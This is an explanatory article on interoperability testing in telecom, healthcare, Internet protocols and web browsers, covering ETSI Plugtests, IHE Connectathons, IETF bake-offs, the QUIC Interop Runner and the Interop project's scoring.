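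Mobile phone tests change as well as the phones. In 2008, ETSI released new versions of its test suites every three weeks. At that rate, it would have updated them about seventeen times in the year after a phone passed. A phone certified that January would therefore have passed somewhat different tests from one certified that December.

| Programme | Who tests | Partner equipment | Sanction | Updates |
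|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi | Independent authorised laboratory; the maker's own laboratory for some changes | Test bed of equipment chosen by the Alliance | Loss of the "Wi-Fi CERTIFIED" mark; plain "Wi-Fi" stays free to use | Retest after material changes; lighter conformance test for some |
| Bluetooth | Accredited facility for the lowest layers; the vendor or anyone it hires for the rest | Mostly validated test systems; some set-ups of the vendor's own | Audits, charges and suspension; probably also the licence to use the technology and name | Full retest if declared features change; otherwise the vendor decides which tests to rerun |
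| Mobile phones (PTCRB) | Accredited laboratory independent of manufacturers | Test systems from several makers in place of the network | Operators can refuse the phone | Test suites themselves change, every three weeks in 2008 |

### Did testing guarantee that phones would work?

Van der Veer and Wiles wrote that, in the experience of ETSI and 3GPP, the mobile programme's level of conformance testing "guarantees interoperability of terminals over the air interface", meaning the radio link between a phone and the network. Yet conformance doesn't normally guarantee interoperability, as they warn elsewhere in the same paper. Both statements can be true only if mobile phones are a special case, and there are some good reasons to think they are.

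One is that the phones don't have to work with each other over this link. When two people call each other, each phone connects to a network. If there are a hundred models of phone and five makers of network equipment, there are 500 pairings to test, roughly a tenth as many as if every model had to work directly with every other. A test system that imitates the network can therefore represent most of the equipment a phone will ever connect to over this link. With Wi-Fi, a great many companies make the devices on both sides of the link, which probably helps explain why the Alliance uses a test bed of real equipment.

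3GPP was also responsible for both the specifications and the tests. When a phone failed and its maker objected, the organisation could correct whichever was wrong and issue the correction within weeks. Its members were willing to pay for that work year after year.

The last condition was wide participation by manufacturers, which came about because mobile operators wanted certified phones. As a result, the typical phone on their networks had passed the tests, and engineers seldom had to deal with one that hadn't. Even excellent tests would have done much less good if half the manufacturers had ignored them.

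"Guarantees" is still too strong. Testing can't rule out every fault, and van der Veer and Wiles support their claim with experience rather than a count of failures in the field. Their employers, ETSI and one of its member companies, also had an interest in the tests' reputation. It would be safer to say that incorrect implementation of the specifications seldom caused radio link failures in phones that passed.

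That more modest claim leaves out many of the failures a customer might notice. The tests examine the phone, so they could miss a fault in the network's equipment. They don't cover what happens beyond the radio link, such as a video call between two incompatible apps. A phone may pass every test and later stop responding because it has run out of memory. Van der Veer and Wiles accept that no amount of standardisation can prevent a breakdown caused by a lack of system resources, though rigorous testing may detect it. Their example of the most irritating kind of failure is a wireless headset that can't connect to a laptop, and the mobile tests don't cover that link either.

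ETSI helped develop the tests for WiMAX, a wireless broadband technology. The WiMAX certification programme combined extensive conformance testing with some interoperability and radio testing. The WiMAX Forum, the industry body behind the programme, also brought manufacturers together at a series of events, some organised with ETSI, to find remaining problems.

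## How multi-vendor test events work

At a plugfest, dozens of companies bring their products to the same building for about a week, whereas a certification laboratory tests one company's product at a time. Plugfest participants usually don't receive a certificate. ETSI has run its Plugtests since 1999. According to its *Testing and interoperability*, ETSI organises about eight a year and accepts anything from an early prototype to a commercial product, as long as it supports the relevant standard.

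One series covers mission-critical communications, the push-to-talk voice, data and video services that police forces, fire brigades and railways are starting to use over 4G and 5G in place of older two-way radios. ETSI (2026) describes in detail the tenth event in the series, held in Sophia Antipolis, France, in May 2026.

### Preparation

ETSI's *Testing, Interoperability and Technical Quality*, a guide for organisers, puts the normal lead time at around six months. In keeping with this, preparations for the May event began in December. Companies registered between mid-January and mid-February, then described the equipment they would bring. A working system needs a client (the app on an officer's phone), a server that sets up and controls the calls, usually a console for the dispatcher in the control room, and a mobile network. The equipment lists name 39 organisations, whose products include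 22 servers and 17 clients.

ETSI's staff wrote the test plan and revised it in response to participants' comments, some of which came up in conference calls held every two weeks. The plan draws on a catalogue of 466 test cases, far more than anyone could run in a week, so the vendors chose which ones to attempt in each session.

From late March, companies connected 36 of their own laboratories to a hub at ETSI over private network links. They spent about three weeks on these connections and almost as long getting the servers to work with the 4G and 5G test networks. In a final week of pre-testing, they ran test cases from the plan over ordinary internet connections. Finding out in April that two products can't connect gives engineers time to fix the problem before travelling to France.

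ETSI found that several vendors had not configured their equipment with the shared settings before the test sessions, and spent a lot of time during the sessions doing so.

Companies arranged the Monday and Friday sessions among themselves. From Tuesday to Thursday, ETSI's software partly randomised the combinations. Companies choosing their own partners would presumably favour ones they already knew, and they are most likely to have tried those combinations before. ETSI also required each server to be tested with at least two different clients.

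### The test session

A session lasted two hours and often involved more than two companies. In 302 of the 356 tests, the teams combined two clients, a server, a dispatcher's console and a network. For each case, they followed the steps in the test plan together and made the checks it prescribed. In a group call, for example, they might check whether the second officer can hear the first.

The teams recorded "OK" if every check succeeded, "not OK" if any failed, and "not applicable" if one of the products lacked the feature. At the end they reviewed the session's report, which ETSI treated as valid only if every company involved had approved it. No referee decided who was right. A vendor that believed its partner had caused a failure could say so in the comments, but the test still counted as a failure of the combination.

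A presentation about Plugtests on ITU's website sets out some rules of conduct for these sessions. The teams choose a secretary to enter the results. They should run as many tests as possible and focus on observing what happens rather than debugging. With five products in a session, a search for one company's bug leaves the other teams idle. Companies can repeat a session after upgrading their equipment. They can also test in private with anyone who agrees, and nobody records those results.

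Two hours was often too short for a test session. According to ETSI, sessions with several vendors typically needed three or four hours to produce meaningful results, and some ended before the teams had finished. On average, teams recorded about three tests per session.

If a test fails, the engineers know that the call didn't connect, but they may not know why. A trace, which is a recording of the messages the products exchanged, can help them find out. They can read it themselves or have software compare each message with the standard. ETSI tried the software method at an event in Kranj, Slovenia, in 2012, where test systems analysed traces of SIP, the protocol that sets up calls, and Diameter, which networks use for tasks such as checking a subscriber's identity. Checking traces against the standard during an interoperability event is the combined method that ETSI's guide describes. ETSI's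 *Report on the automatic conformance review during the IMS plugtest 2012* (2013) summarises the experience.

### Reports to the vendors and the standards committee

Under a non-disclosure agreement, each company sees detailed results only for its own sessions. The public sees totals. No product receives a certificate, and ETSI regards product testing as mostly outside its responsibilities.

The events exist mainly to validate standards, so each one also produces a list of faults in the standards. The list from the May event had nine. In one of 3GPP's specifications for video, a table gives the number of a data field twice, as 24 in decimal and as 00010111 in binary, which is 23. Two programmers could both follow the table and label the same field differently, if one copied the decimal number and the other copied the binary. A conformance test would fail one of them, depending on which number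 the test's author had copied.

Six of the nine faults concern reporting users' locations, an area where ETSI had just expanded its tests. In several places the specification is unclear about how a device should answer a request. Engineers seem to find the most faults in the newest parts of a specification, which the fewest people have tried to implement.

ETSI (2025) lists twelve faults that participants found at a railway event in Paris in October 2025. One is a reference to the internet standard RFC 7253 instead of RFC 7523. A less obvious one is an ambiguous identifier in a message about a user's settings. Some passages of the specifications suggest that it identifies the person, while others suggest that it identifies the client software. ETSI notes that vendors seem to have understood it differently. Products that treat it differently might still work together until a user logs in on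 two devices.

ETSI had started sending the observations from the May event to the responsible 3GPP groups by the time it published its report in June. It also adds new test cases to its own test specification, so the next event starts with a longer list of tests.

### Why unfinished products benefit most

If the product with the wrong field number is still a prototype, an engineer can change one line of code in the evening and repeat the test before the end of the week. If a police force already has the product on ten thousand phones, the same correction requires an update to every phone, and the maker may have to repeat some certification tests. If other companies have meanwhile adapted their servers to the wrong number, the corrected phones will fail with those servers.

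A company with a finished product also has a stake in how the committee resolves an ambiguity. If 3GPP decides that the field is number 24, every company that shipped 23 has to pay for the change and so has reason to argue against it. A company that only has a prototype can accept either number. Van der Veer and Wiles report that companies find the events help them get products to market faster, because they can debug the products early.

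But a vendor can also bring a product too early. If a client can't register with a server, its partners can't test anything with it and lose two hours. The weeks of remote preparation are partly meant to prevent this.

### What the pass rates measure

ETSI (2025) also reported on the ninth mission-critical event, held in Texas in February 2025. The three most recent reports give these figures.

| Event | Sessions | Tests run | Passed | Faults found in the standards |
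|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, February 2025 | 146 | 174 | 83.3% | 14 |
| Paris (railways), October 2025 | 95 | 331 | 95.5% | 12 |
| Sophia Antipolis, May 2026 | 112 | 356 | 92.1% | 9 |

Earlier results offer little support for ETSI's (2026) claim that the latest one confirms "the growing maturity of mission-critical communications". The share was already 92% in 2018, when 31 vendors completed 2,000 tests, according to 3GPP's *Mission critical voice, video and data tests* (2018). ETSI (2021) reported 97.6% of about 1,300 tests, and ETSI (2023) reported 95% of more than 1,500.

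A narrower comparison better supports ETSI's claim. In tests with two clients, a server, a dispatcher's console and a 4G or 5G network, the vendors passed 41 of 54 (76%) in Texas and 278 of 302 (92%) in Sophia Antipolis. ETSI had suggested that the low figure in Texas might be because more vendors had to work together in each session. Since the vendors later did much better with the same arrangement, the products or the preparation must have improved, or the vendors chose easier tests.

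That last possibility is one reason a pass rate from a test event doesn't estimate how often products fail in the market. The vendors volunteered, and they picked the cases. ETSI left out the results of pre-testing, where the companies presumably found and fixed many of the simpler faults, and it acknowledges that the high rate is partly due to good preparation. Tests that the teams didn't have time to run don't count as failures. Neither do missing features, although a customer who needs one would consider its absence a failure. Since ETSI counts only reports that all parties approve, a company could in principle keep a failure out of the totals by withholding its approval.

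The choice of participants can greatly affect an event's results, because every connection involves two products. In an invented example, half the products on a market are well prepared. Two well-prepared products pass 95% of their tests together, and any other pair passes 60%. If only the well-prepared products come to the event, the organisers will report a pass rate of 95%. A customer who buys two products at random will get two well-prepared ones only a quarter of the time, so the market average will be about 69%. There is a gap like this whenever weaker products stay away.

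The results are also somewhat biased in the other direction. Many of the products are unfinished, and their makers will fix some of the 28 failures from May before the products go on sale. The event may well make the products that took part look worse than they will be in use.

The totals, including the figure of 92%, also don't show a buyer what nobody tested. ETSI's chart of the railway event lists 21 clients and 15 servers, and marks 94 of the 315 possible pairs (30%) as tested. In Texas, vendors passed 11 of the 15 tests in which two servers had to work with each other, as they would if two neighbouring police forces had bought from different suppliers. ETSI's summary of the May 2026 event lists connections between servers among the things that participants tested, but its table of results contains no completed test of that kind.

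### Bluetooth's UnPlugFests

The Bluetooth SIG holds its own test events for members, called UnPlugFests. The SIG's *UnPlugFest 61* reports that 275 people from 67 companies tested 145 platforms at one event, for more than 1,800 hours in total. Engineers bring products that their companies have not yet released or even announced. According to the SIG, they meet in a neutral venue closed to the public and sign a confidentiality agreement.

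An UnPlugFest is separate from Bluetooth qualification, which a company can complete without ever connecting its product to a competitor's. At an UnPlugFest, a company spends nearly all its time testing its product with competitors' products, and it leaves with a list of bugs but no certificate. The SIG quotes one attendee who calls UnPlugFest testing "mandatory" for Bluetooth developers. Qualification doesn't require it, but it is a good idea for a company that has combined parts from different suppliers.

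Bluetooth SIG's *Getting Ready for Interoperability Testing at UPF* describes several kinds of session. Some events include robustness sessions, in which companies test how their products handle malformed text and other invalid behaviour.

In prototyping sessions, engineers try out features from the SIG's unfinished specifications. The purpose is to test the specification, as at a Plugtest. The SIG records the results and passes them, without the companies' names, to the board that reviews drafts. A company can therefore expose a flaw in a draft with a half-built prototype without revealing how far along its prototype is.

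### The IHE Connectathon

Hospitals buy software from many suppliers. IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise) writes integration profiles that specify how systems should use existing standards for a particular task, such as sharing documents. Each profile divides the task into roles, called "actors", such as sending documents or storing them. To take part in a Connectathon, a week-long test event, a supplier registers the combinations of profile and role that its product supports.

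Test events vary widely in size. IHE-Europe's *IHE Connectathon* describes one with 90 companies, 115 systems and 300 engineers, where 57 of the systems took part in tests of a single document-sharing profile. According to IHE's *Connectathon Organization and Execution*, a small group needs only a network, written test definitions, and a way to watch the tests and record the results, and can manage all of it with ordinary office software.

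A company that makes software for hospital wards might attend one of the larger events to test whether it can send a discharge summary to another company's archive. Weeks beforehand, its engineers would run preparatory tests with IHE's tools. IHE's test platform, Gazelle, includes simulators that stand in for other systems and are available all year, according to IHE's *Gazelle general information*. These tests only establish that the company is ready to attend, and IHE says they are not a full test suite.

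At the event, the engineers sit at a small table. According to IHE-Europe's *The IHE Connectathon*, an engineer normally selects a test in Gazelle, sees a list of possible partners and walks over to one of them. For document sharing, the organisers assign some of the partners and the patients in advance, according to IHE's *NA Connectathon 2021 Week Resources*. This presumably keeps engineers from finding out halfway through a test that the archive has no record of the patient.

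The ward system now sends the summary, and the archive stores it. If the engineers route the messages through Gazelle's proxy, the platform keeps a copy that they can check against the profile. Perhaps the ward system wrote the date of birth in the wrong format and the archive accepted it anyway. The two engineers might have called the test a success because the document arrived, but a third company's archive might reject the same document.

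The engineers save the evidence in Gazelle, and a monitor who works for neither company decides whether the test succeeded. IHE-Europe notes that if the test fails, the engineers can correct their software and try again in the same week. The ward system's engineers then have to repeat the test with other archives, because IHE gives credit only when a product completes the required tests with a required number of partners. Requiring several partners makes it less likely that two products pass because they share a mistake.

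IHE probably needs monitors more than ETSI does because it publishes the successful companies' names. Two companies that agreed to overlook a failure at a Plugtest would mostly deceive themselves, but at a Connectathon they would both gain a place in a public results table that hospitals consult. According to a 2016 press release on PresseBox, the table is particularly important to buyers, and the European Commission had recommended a number of IHE profiles for public procurement.

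The monitors are independent, but grading still involves some judgement. The organisers assign the final grades by hand, based on the tests that monitors have verified, and they admit in *Connectathon Results Posted in Gazelle Test Management*, a notice to participants, that they might have missed something. According to the notice, a company may also miss the result it hoped for because it withdrew, failed to complete the tests with enough partners, or had no partner to test with because nobody else had registered a matching system. The last is not the company's fault, but a hospital looking at the public table can't tell any of these cases apart from a company that didn't attend. For the same reason, nobody can calculate a failure rate from the table.

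A listing in the results table is only some evidence that a product will work in a hospital. The company may have corrected its software during the event and never put the correction into the version it sells. Its developers were also present and could adjust any setting, whereas a hospital has its own technicians and years of accumulated records.

Security settings are another example. Systems prove their identity to each other with digital certificates, but only some systems also check that the certificate contains the right network name. IHE-Europe's *Preparatory tests* says that the organisers deliberately issue certificates that work with both kinds of system. This is sensible, since engineers could otherwise spend much of the week on certificates. But if a hospital's own certificate for the archive contains the wrong name, a ward system that checks names will refuse to connect, even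 though it passed every test with that archive at the Connectathon. The hospital would do well to test the two products together, with its own certificates, before it signs the contract.

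## The IETF's rule of independent implementations, and testing every pair

On 4 December 1978, a group of researchers met at a military engineering centre in Reston, Virginia, to see whether their versions of TCP could connect to each other. TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol, delivers data complete and in order across an unreliable network. Four programs were ready to test, each running on a different kind of machine, according to Computer History Wiki's *TCP and IP bake offs*. Bob Braden wrote the one for an IBM mainframe. In an exchange reproduced in Haverty's *notable "bakeoffs"* (2014), a post to a mailing list on Internet history, he remembers that the specification kept changing and that the programs were "a bit on the buggy side". A TCP program can also connect to itself, and Braden expects that everyone had started with that test. Passing it showed little about whether a program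 could connect to the others, just as an AI agent's success in self-play shows little about how it will do with other agents.

Six programs took part in the next session, in California in January 1979. Jack Haverty, who was there, recalls in *internet-history Digest, Vol 84, Issue 4* (2014) that each team had an office for the day and kept working until everyone could connect with everyone else. To do so, they had to settle details such as the checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damaged data.

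Postel (1987), in *TCP and IP Bake Off*, explains that because few programs existed and the specification was unfinished, the only way to find out whether a program was correct was to test it against the others and argue about the results. The argument was as likely to change the specification as the program. Jon Postel, who ran these "bake offs", then used the results to write the TCP specification, and according to Haverty he tried to make it match the working programs as closely as possible.

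### The scoring of 1980

For a third event, held over the network in April 1980, Postel set out a points system with divisions named after boxing weights.

| Division | What earns points | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Featherweight | Connecting to yourself | 10 |
| Middleweight | Connecting to another team's TCP | 20 for each partner |
| Heavyweight | Difficult cases, and crashing your opponents | 100 |
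| Host and gateway | Features of IP, the protocol beneath TCP, and exposing faulty gateways | 120 |
| Bonus | Most connections, longest conversation, excuses | 150 |

A team with five partners could earn 100 points in the middleweight division, ten times what it could earn by connecting to itself. The last three totals count each item once. Postel says many of the tests apply separately to each partner but doesn't say which, so the real maximum was probably higher.

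Half of the points in the two lightest divisions were for a complete conversation through a "flakeway", a gateway that deliberately dropped, damaged and reordered some of the data. Two programs that work over a perfect connection may never have used the parts of their code that recover from losses. Postel also gave no points to a team that switched off its checksum test. With the test off, two programs that calculated the checksum differently could have appeared compatible.

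The heavyweight division of the TCP tests gave teams 30 points for crashing an opponent's implementation with messages that the specification allowed, and 20 for crashing it with messages that the specification forbade. ETSI's testers can't make two ordinary telephones send forbidden messages, but the TCP teams could send them because they wrote their own test programs.

### Two implementations from different code bases

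The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the Internet's protocols, later wrote a version of this practice into its rules. It publishes standards in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). RFC 2026, from 1996, set up three levels: Proposed Standard, Draft Standard and Standard. A specification could reach the second level only with a report documenting that at least two implementations from different code bases worked together. To reach the third, it also had to be widely deployed.

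The words "different code bases" matter because the rule is a test of the document. If two teams share only the text and their products work together, the text probably contains what an engineer needs. But if the teams share code, the code may have supplied something that the text left out. One of the six TCP programs of 1979 was a port of another, so those two would have counted as one implementation.

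Even two fully independent teams can read an unclear sentence the same way. Suppose nine engineers in ten would read it one way and the tenth another. Two teams will disagree, and so discover the problem, only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). With ten teams, the chance that at least one disagrees with the rest rises to about 65%. These figures assume that each team works from the text alone. In practice, the engineers who implement a draft have often followed the discussions behind it and know what its authors meant, unlike an engineer who picks up the document ten years later.

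Tests between independent products can still help find ambiguities, as IETF Journal's *Networking Research* notes in its account of one such test for NETCONF, a protocol for configuring network equipment.

### What changed in 2011

*Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011; RFC 6410) merged the top two levels into one, called Internet Standard. To reach it, a specification now needs at least two independent implementations that work together and are in wide and successful use. It must have no known errors that would stop a new implementation from working with existing ones, and no unused features that make it much more complicated to implement. If it relies on patents, at least two parties must have obtained licences independently.

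The IETF stopped requiring a formal interoperability report, reasoning that "deployment and use is sufficient to show interoperability". *Running code at IETF* (2021), an essay published by APNIC, the Internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, calls this evasive. The IETF's argument has some merit, since millions of users will try combinations that no test plan includes. But wide deployment comes late, when a mistake in the specification is hard to correct, and it can hide errors that products share, like the wrong header length. The criterion about known errors helps only if someone has reported them.

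The main purpose of the change was to get more specifications to the top level, because very few were advancing. In August 2021, APNIC counted 3,806 Proposed Standards, 139 documents left at the abandoned middle level and 122 that made up Internet Standards. By those figures, 3% had reached the top. (APNIC gives 2.5%, but it divides by a total of 4,832, and its three groups add up to only 4,067.) Of the 122, 26 had appeared since the 2011 change and 28 in the 2000s, which doesn't look like much of an acceleration. The comparison is rough, though, because the IETF can now promote an old RFC without publishing a new one.

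Most specifications never take the step that requires two implementations. A Proposed Standard usually needs none, and APNIC thinks many participants see no practical difference between the two levels.

Some IETF working groups ask for more. The group responsible for routing between networks commonly wants implementation reports before it will advance a draft. But in the group for the domain name system, some software vendors have refused to write any code until a draft becomes a Proposed Standard, partly to discourage new features, so their engineers discover any problems only after publication.

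At hackathons, programmers spend a few days implementing drafts, which gives the drafts' authors earlier feedback. According to the IETF's *Bringing together open standards and open source in 2016* (2016), programmers at the previous year's three hackathons found problems in standards that working groups were still writing.

The 2011 rules are still in force, but the IETF is preparing a replacement for both RFCs. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft from June, keeps the requirement of two independent implementations and still doesn't require a report. Salz and Bradner's slides for the IETF's 126th meeting, *2026bis update* (2026), list another round of comments and a review by an area director among the remaining steps.

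### From a spreadsheet to the QUIC Interop Runner

QUIC is a newer protocol that does much of TCP's work, with encryption built in. Web browsers and large sites use it to carry web pages. By the time the IETF approved the specification in May 2021, many companies had been building and testing implementations for years.

At first, engineers tested by hand. IETF's *QUIC interop matrix*, from the hackathon at the 100th meeting, is a grid that pairs eleven clients with servers of the same eleven names. Engineers typed H in a cell for a successful opening handshake, D for data and C for a proper close. They had filled in more than half of the 121 cells, but fewer than a third of the filled cells had all three letters. An empty cell might mean that the combination had failed or that nobody had had time to try it.

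Such a grid also went out of date quickly. *Observing the Evolution of QUIC Implementations* (2018) followed the public test servers for about five months and found that teams often needed between fifteen days and a month to catch up with each new draft. Some of the changes broke interoperability, so a cell could become wrong within days if one of the two teams moved to the next draft.

Seemann and Iyengar (2020), in *Automating QUIC interoperability testing*, present the QUIC Interop Runner, a program that does this work automatically. Each team packages its product as a container, which bundles the product with everything it needs to run. The team then publishes the container and adds it to the runner's list. Each team maintains its own entry, and the runner fetches the current version.

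For each test, the runner starts a client from one team, a server from another and a simulated network between them. One log from December 2025 shows a client called picoquic fetching a series of files from a server called lsquic (QUIC Interop Runner, 2025). The simulator delayed the data by 15 milliseconds and dropped 30% of it in each direction, much as the flakeway did in 1980. At that rate, a message and its reply both get through on the first attempt only about half the time (0.7 × 0.7), so both programs must recover from losses to pass.

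Other test cases check specific features, such as resuming an earlier connection or changing encryption keys partway through a transfer. In a log from April 2025, Meta's client downloads a 26-megabyte file from Amazon's server while two other programs compete for the same connection. If a product doesn't support a feature, the runner skips the test and doesn't count it as a failure.

The runner then enters the result in a matrix, with clients across the top and servers down the side. Ten implementations that can play both roles fill 100 cells per test. Ten of those cells pair a product with itself, and the other 90 cover the 45 different pairs in both directions. IETF's *Automating interoperability testing to improve open standards for the Internet* (2020) counted thirteen implementations, of which two were only servers and one was only a client. That gives 11 clients and 12 servers, or 132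 cells per test. One more product with both roles would add 24. The runner updates its results page several times a day, which no team could match by testing by hand. Older results stay available, so an engineer can look up roughly when a cell changed from a pass to a failure and check what either team changed that day.

The pattern of failures also helps with diagnosis. If one client fails with eleven of twelve servers, the client's team should probably investigate first. A failure in only one pair suggests a quirk of that pair, such as one product taking 8 seconds to answer when the other waits only 6. If the products split into two groups, and products work within their own group but not with the other, the specification may be ambiguous. These patterns only suggest where to look, because the majority can be wrong.

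Seemann and Iyengar report that developers of ten implementations used the runner. That is good evidence that engineers found it helpful, but it doesn't show how many faults the runner caught. *Video Streaming Over QUIC* (2025) points out that the tests don't cover video streaming and mostly use each product's default method for avoiding congestion, without comparing alternatives.

### Faults that remained

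Ang, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Blackbox Noncompliance Checker for QUIC Server Implementations*, used a different method to look for faults in 19 QUIC servers. Their tool sends each server many sequences of valid and invalid messages, with varying pauses, and records the replies. It uses the replies to build a model of how each server moves between states, then compares the models in pairs. When two servers respond differently to the same sequence, at least one may be breaking the specification, so the researchers investigate.

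They found 55 errors in the 19 implementations, an average of nearly three each, and an ambiguity in the specification that made it easy for an attacker to disable a server. At least five of the implementations, including Meta's and Amazon's, also appear in the runner's logs from 2025. Ordinary clients would rarely trigger many of these faults because they don't send deliberately invalid messages at unexpected moments, so Postel's "dirty blows" would have been a better way to look for them.

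Like the rule of two implementations, the comparison can't reveal a mistake that every team has made. Nineteen teams are less likely than two to all make the same mistake, but a misleading sentence in the specification could still lead them to.

### Media over QUIC

Engineers are now building a similar runner for Media over QUIC, a protocol for live video and other media that the IETF is still writing. The participants include Google, Meta, Cisco and Cloudflare. According to *Interop status*, a page of notes on the protocol's testing, the runner's report for 9 May 2026 listed 20 passes, 71 failures and 14 skipped tests. Excluding the skipped tests, 22% passed, compared with 92% at ETSI's event in France the same month.

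The two figures measure different things. ETSI's vendors came prepared and chose their own tests, whereas the Media over QUIC runner publishes every result, including the failures of unfinished products. Its participants also don't all support the same draft. In February the runner was testing draft 14, and most of its dozen or so tests passed. It then moved to draft 16 and added many more combinations. By May some teams already had draft 17 working, but draft 14 still had the widest support. Many of the 71 failures may therefore come from products built to different drafts, as the two FDDI products were in 1988.

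## How browser makers test against shared web tests

Browser makers check whether their browsers agree by running the same conformance tests on each one separately and comparing the results. This method is indirect because browsers seldom connect to each other, whereas the QUIC runner can connect a client to a server and check whether a file arrives. Firefox and Safari still have to agree because the same web page must work in both, and the person who wrote it may have tried it only in Chrome.

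Video calls are an exception because the WebRTC standard lets two browsers exchange sound and pictures directly. Even if each browser passes all its own WebRTC tests, a call between them could still fail, just as the 8-second answer failed with the 6-second wait.

### Web Platform Tests

The shared tests are in a public repository called Web Platform Tests. A typical test is a small web page with a script that checks one thing, such as whether a box is in the right place. Anyone can contribute a test, according to *Interop 2022* (2022), a post by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

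The browser makers write tests too. Chromium's *web platform tests*, a guide for programmers working on the code behind Chrome and Edge, explains that changes to shared tests go both ways between Chromium's own copy and the public repository. When a Google engineer writes a shared test for a new feature, Apple and Mozilla get it as well. According to Bocoup's *WPT an overview and history*, if the companies disagree about a change to the suite, they discuss a written proposal, and a core team decides anything they can't resolve.

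According to the Interop Project's draft guide, *Document how the dashboard scoring works*, preview versions of Chrome and Firefox run the whole test suite after every change to it, and preview versions of Edge and Safari run it every three hours. Released versions run it daily. Each run takes one to three hours. The results appear on a public website, where a Safari engineer or a web developer deciding whether to use a feature can look up exactly which tests Firefox fails. At an ETSI event, by contrast, a company sees detailed results only for its own sessions.

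### From a disputed behaviour to a fix

CSS Anchor Positioning lets a web page attach one element to another, such as a tooltip to a button. Jake Archibald tried it before he joined Mozilla, when only Chrome and Safari had it. In Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026* (2026), he recalls that even simple uses gave "wildly inconsistent" results. A browser could score well on the feature's tests and still behave differently from the others, because some differences had no test and some tests contradicted the specification. Archibald says such contradictions usually happen when someone writes a test to match a particular browser.

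For example, suppose the specification says that a tooltip with no room below its button moves above it. The first browser with the feature moves the tooltip to the right instead, and one of its engineers writes a test that accepts only that position. A second company's browser then fails the test because it follows the specification.

The second company could copy the first browser and earn the point. If it objects instead, the group responsible for the specification has to decide whether to keep the text or change it to match the first browser. If the group keeps the text, someone corrects the test, and the first browser fails until its maker fixes it. Changing the text may be better if thousands of websites already rely on tooltips appearing on the right. In its 2022 post, Mozilla listed standards that don't match the behaviour sites depend on among the main causes of incompatibility.

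With the real feature, Mozilla objected. It reported the problems to the groups responsible for the specifications and made sure the problems got priority, although this delayed the feature in Firefox. According to Archibald, the specifications became less ambiguous, the tests improved and browsers became more reliable. Some corrections came too late for that year's scores, so the companies continued the work in 2026.

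### How the companies choose what to work on

The scores come from the Interop project, in which browser makers agree each year on a set of features to make consistent across their browsers. The project began as "Compat 2021", without the Safari and Firefox teams, according to *The success of Interop 2024*, a WebKit post from Apple's browser team. The members are now Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Igalia, a company that contributes to browser engines, which turn a page's code into what the user sees.

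Anyone can propose a feature. web.dev's *Submit your proposals for Interop 2027* (2026) asks for a stable specification, a good set of tests and no outstanding objections from browser makers. The Interop Project's *Interop Proposers Guide* explains that the tests are essential because the score is the percentage of tests passed. For 2026, the group received more than 150 proposals and accepted 33, which it combined into 20 "focus areas".

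The Interop Project's *Interop 2024 Process* sets out the rules for one year. The six participating organisations first removed proposals that didn't qualify, including features that already worked the same way everywhere. Each organisation then nominated up to 40 of the rest, and proposals with no nominations dropped out. Finally, the organisations ranked the remaining proposals. With 20 left, first place was worth 20 points and last place was worth 1.

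Any organisation could also eliminate a proposal by objecting to it, without giving a reason. Even if the other five organisations had all ranked a proposal first, giving it 100 points, one objection would have eliminated it.

There is a good case for such a veto. Slides for the *Interop 2023 TPAC breakout*, a session at a meeting of W3C, the web's main standards body, described the project to proposers as "not a process for making browser vendors work on things they're opposed to". Nobody can compel Apple to add a feature to Safari. If the other vendors outvoted Apple and Apple then did nothing, the feature would stay on the scoreboard all year without working consistently across browsers.

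The Interop Project publishes every browser's failures but keeps confidential which company blocked a proposal, and this secrecy is harder to defend. An early draft of the project's *2025 proposal selection process* would have accepted any proposal with two supporters and no objection. A later revision relied more on the group's judgement of whether it had reached consensus. In the discussion of that revision, Microsoft argued that positions should be public and Google said it preferred to work in the open, but the rankings stayed confidential. Microsoft (2026) was still asking for "fewer behind-closed-doors blockers" in February. It also publishes a separate dashboard of long-running problems that it considers important to developers. Some features from that dashboard later became Interop focus areas, so a company that loses the private argument can still apply some public pressure.

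### A browser's own score and the shared score

Each browser has its own score, based on the tests it passes. The project also calculates an overall "Interop" score, which Mozilla's *Announcing Interop 2023* (2023) defines as the share of tests that all the main engines pass. This overall score can be much lower than the individual scores. Suppose there are 100 tests and three browsers, each of which fails ten. If they all fail the same ten, every browser scores 90% and the Interop score is also 90%. If no two fail the same test, every browser still scores 90% but the Interop score is only 70%. A web developer who wants a page to work in all three browsers can safely use only the behaviours covered by those 70 tests.

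The real figures for 2024 were close to the second case. According to Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2025* (2025), the released version of each engine passed 98% of the tests, and 95% of the tests passed in every engine. The engines must mostly have failed different tests, because otherwise the shared score would have been nearer 98%.

Tests often contain several checks, and a browser gets partial credit for passing some of them. Docs.rs' *wptreport 0.0.5*, software that follows the project's scoring method, averages the test scores in each area. If an area has one test with 98 checks and another with two, a browser that passes all 98 and one of the two scores 75%, although it has passed 99 of 100 checks. Averaging by test keeps a very large test from dominating the score, but a single check in a small test can change the score a lot.

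The focus areas seem to count equally. WebKit's *Announcing Interop 2026* says that four of them make up 20% of the year's score, as they would if 20 areas were weighted equally.

One of the four is a more powerful version of attr(), which lets a page's styling use values from its HTML. In February, Chrome and Edge passed about 94% of its tests and the other browsers about 11%, according to *Interop 2026 browser scoreboard* (2026) in the web developer newsletter Bytes. If Firefox alone had caught up, it would have gained 83 percentage points on one twentieth of its score, raising the total by about four points. The shared score would not have risen, because Safari would still have failed those tests.

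### What the rise in scores shows

The shared scores have risen steeply within each year.

| Project year | Versions tested | Start | End or latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Released | 46% | 95% |
| 2025 | Apparently released | 25% | 95% |
| 2025 | Preview | 29% | 97% |
| 2026 | Apparently preview | 39% | 89% (late August) |

The first two rows come from Mozilla, the third from WebKit's *Interop 2025*, and the 2026 figures from Igalia's *Tell the Interop team what web features you want to see made* (2026). On 3 September the preview versions of Chrome and Edge scored 98, Firefox 96 and Safari 92, according to web.dev. If little changed in the days between, Safari's failures alone accounted for about 8 of the 11 points missing from the shared score.

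These figures are good evidence that web developers can now rely on many features that they couldn't before. The score fell from 97% at the end of 2025 to 39% at the start of 2026 mostly because the companies had chosen new features, and they look for ones on which browsers still differ. Comparing scores between years is therefore a poor way to measure changes in the consistency of the web as a whole.

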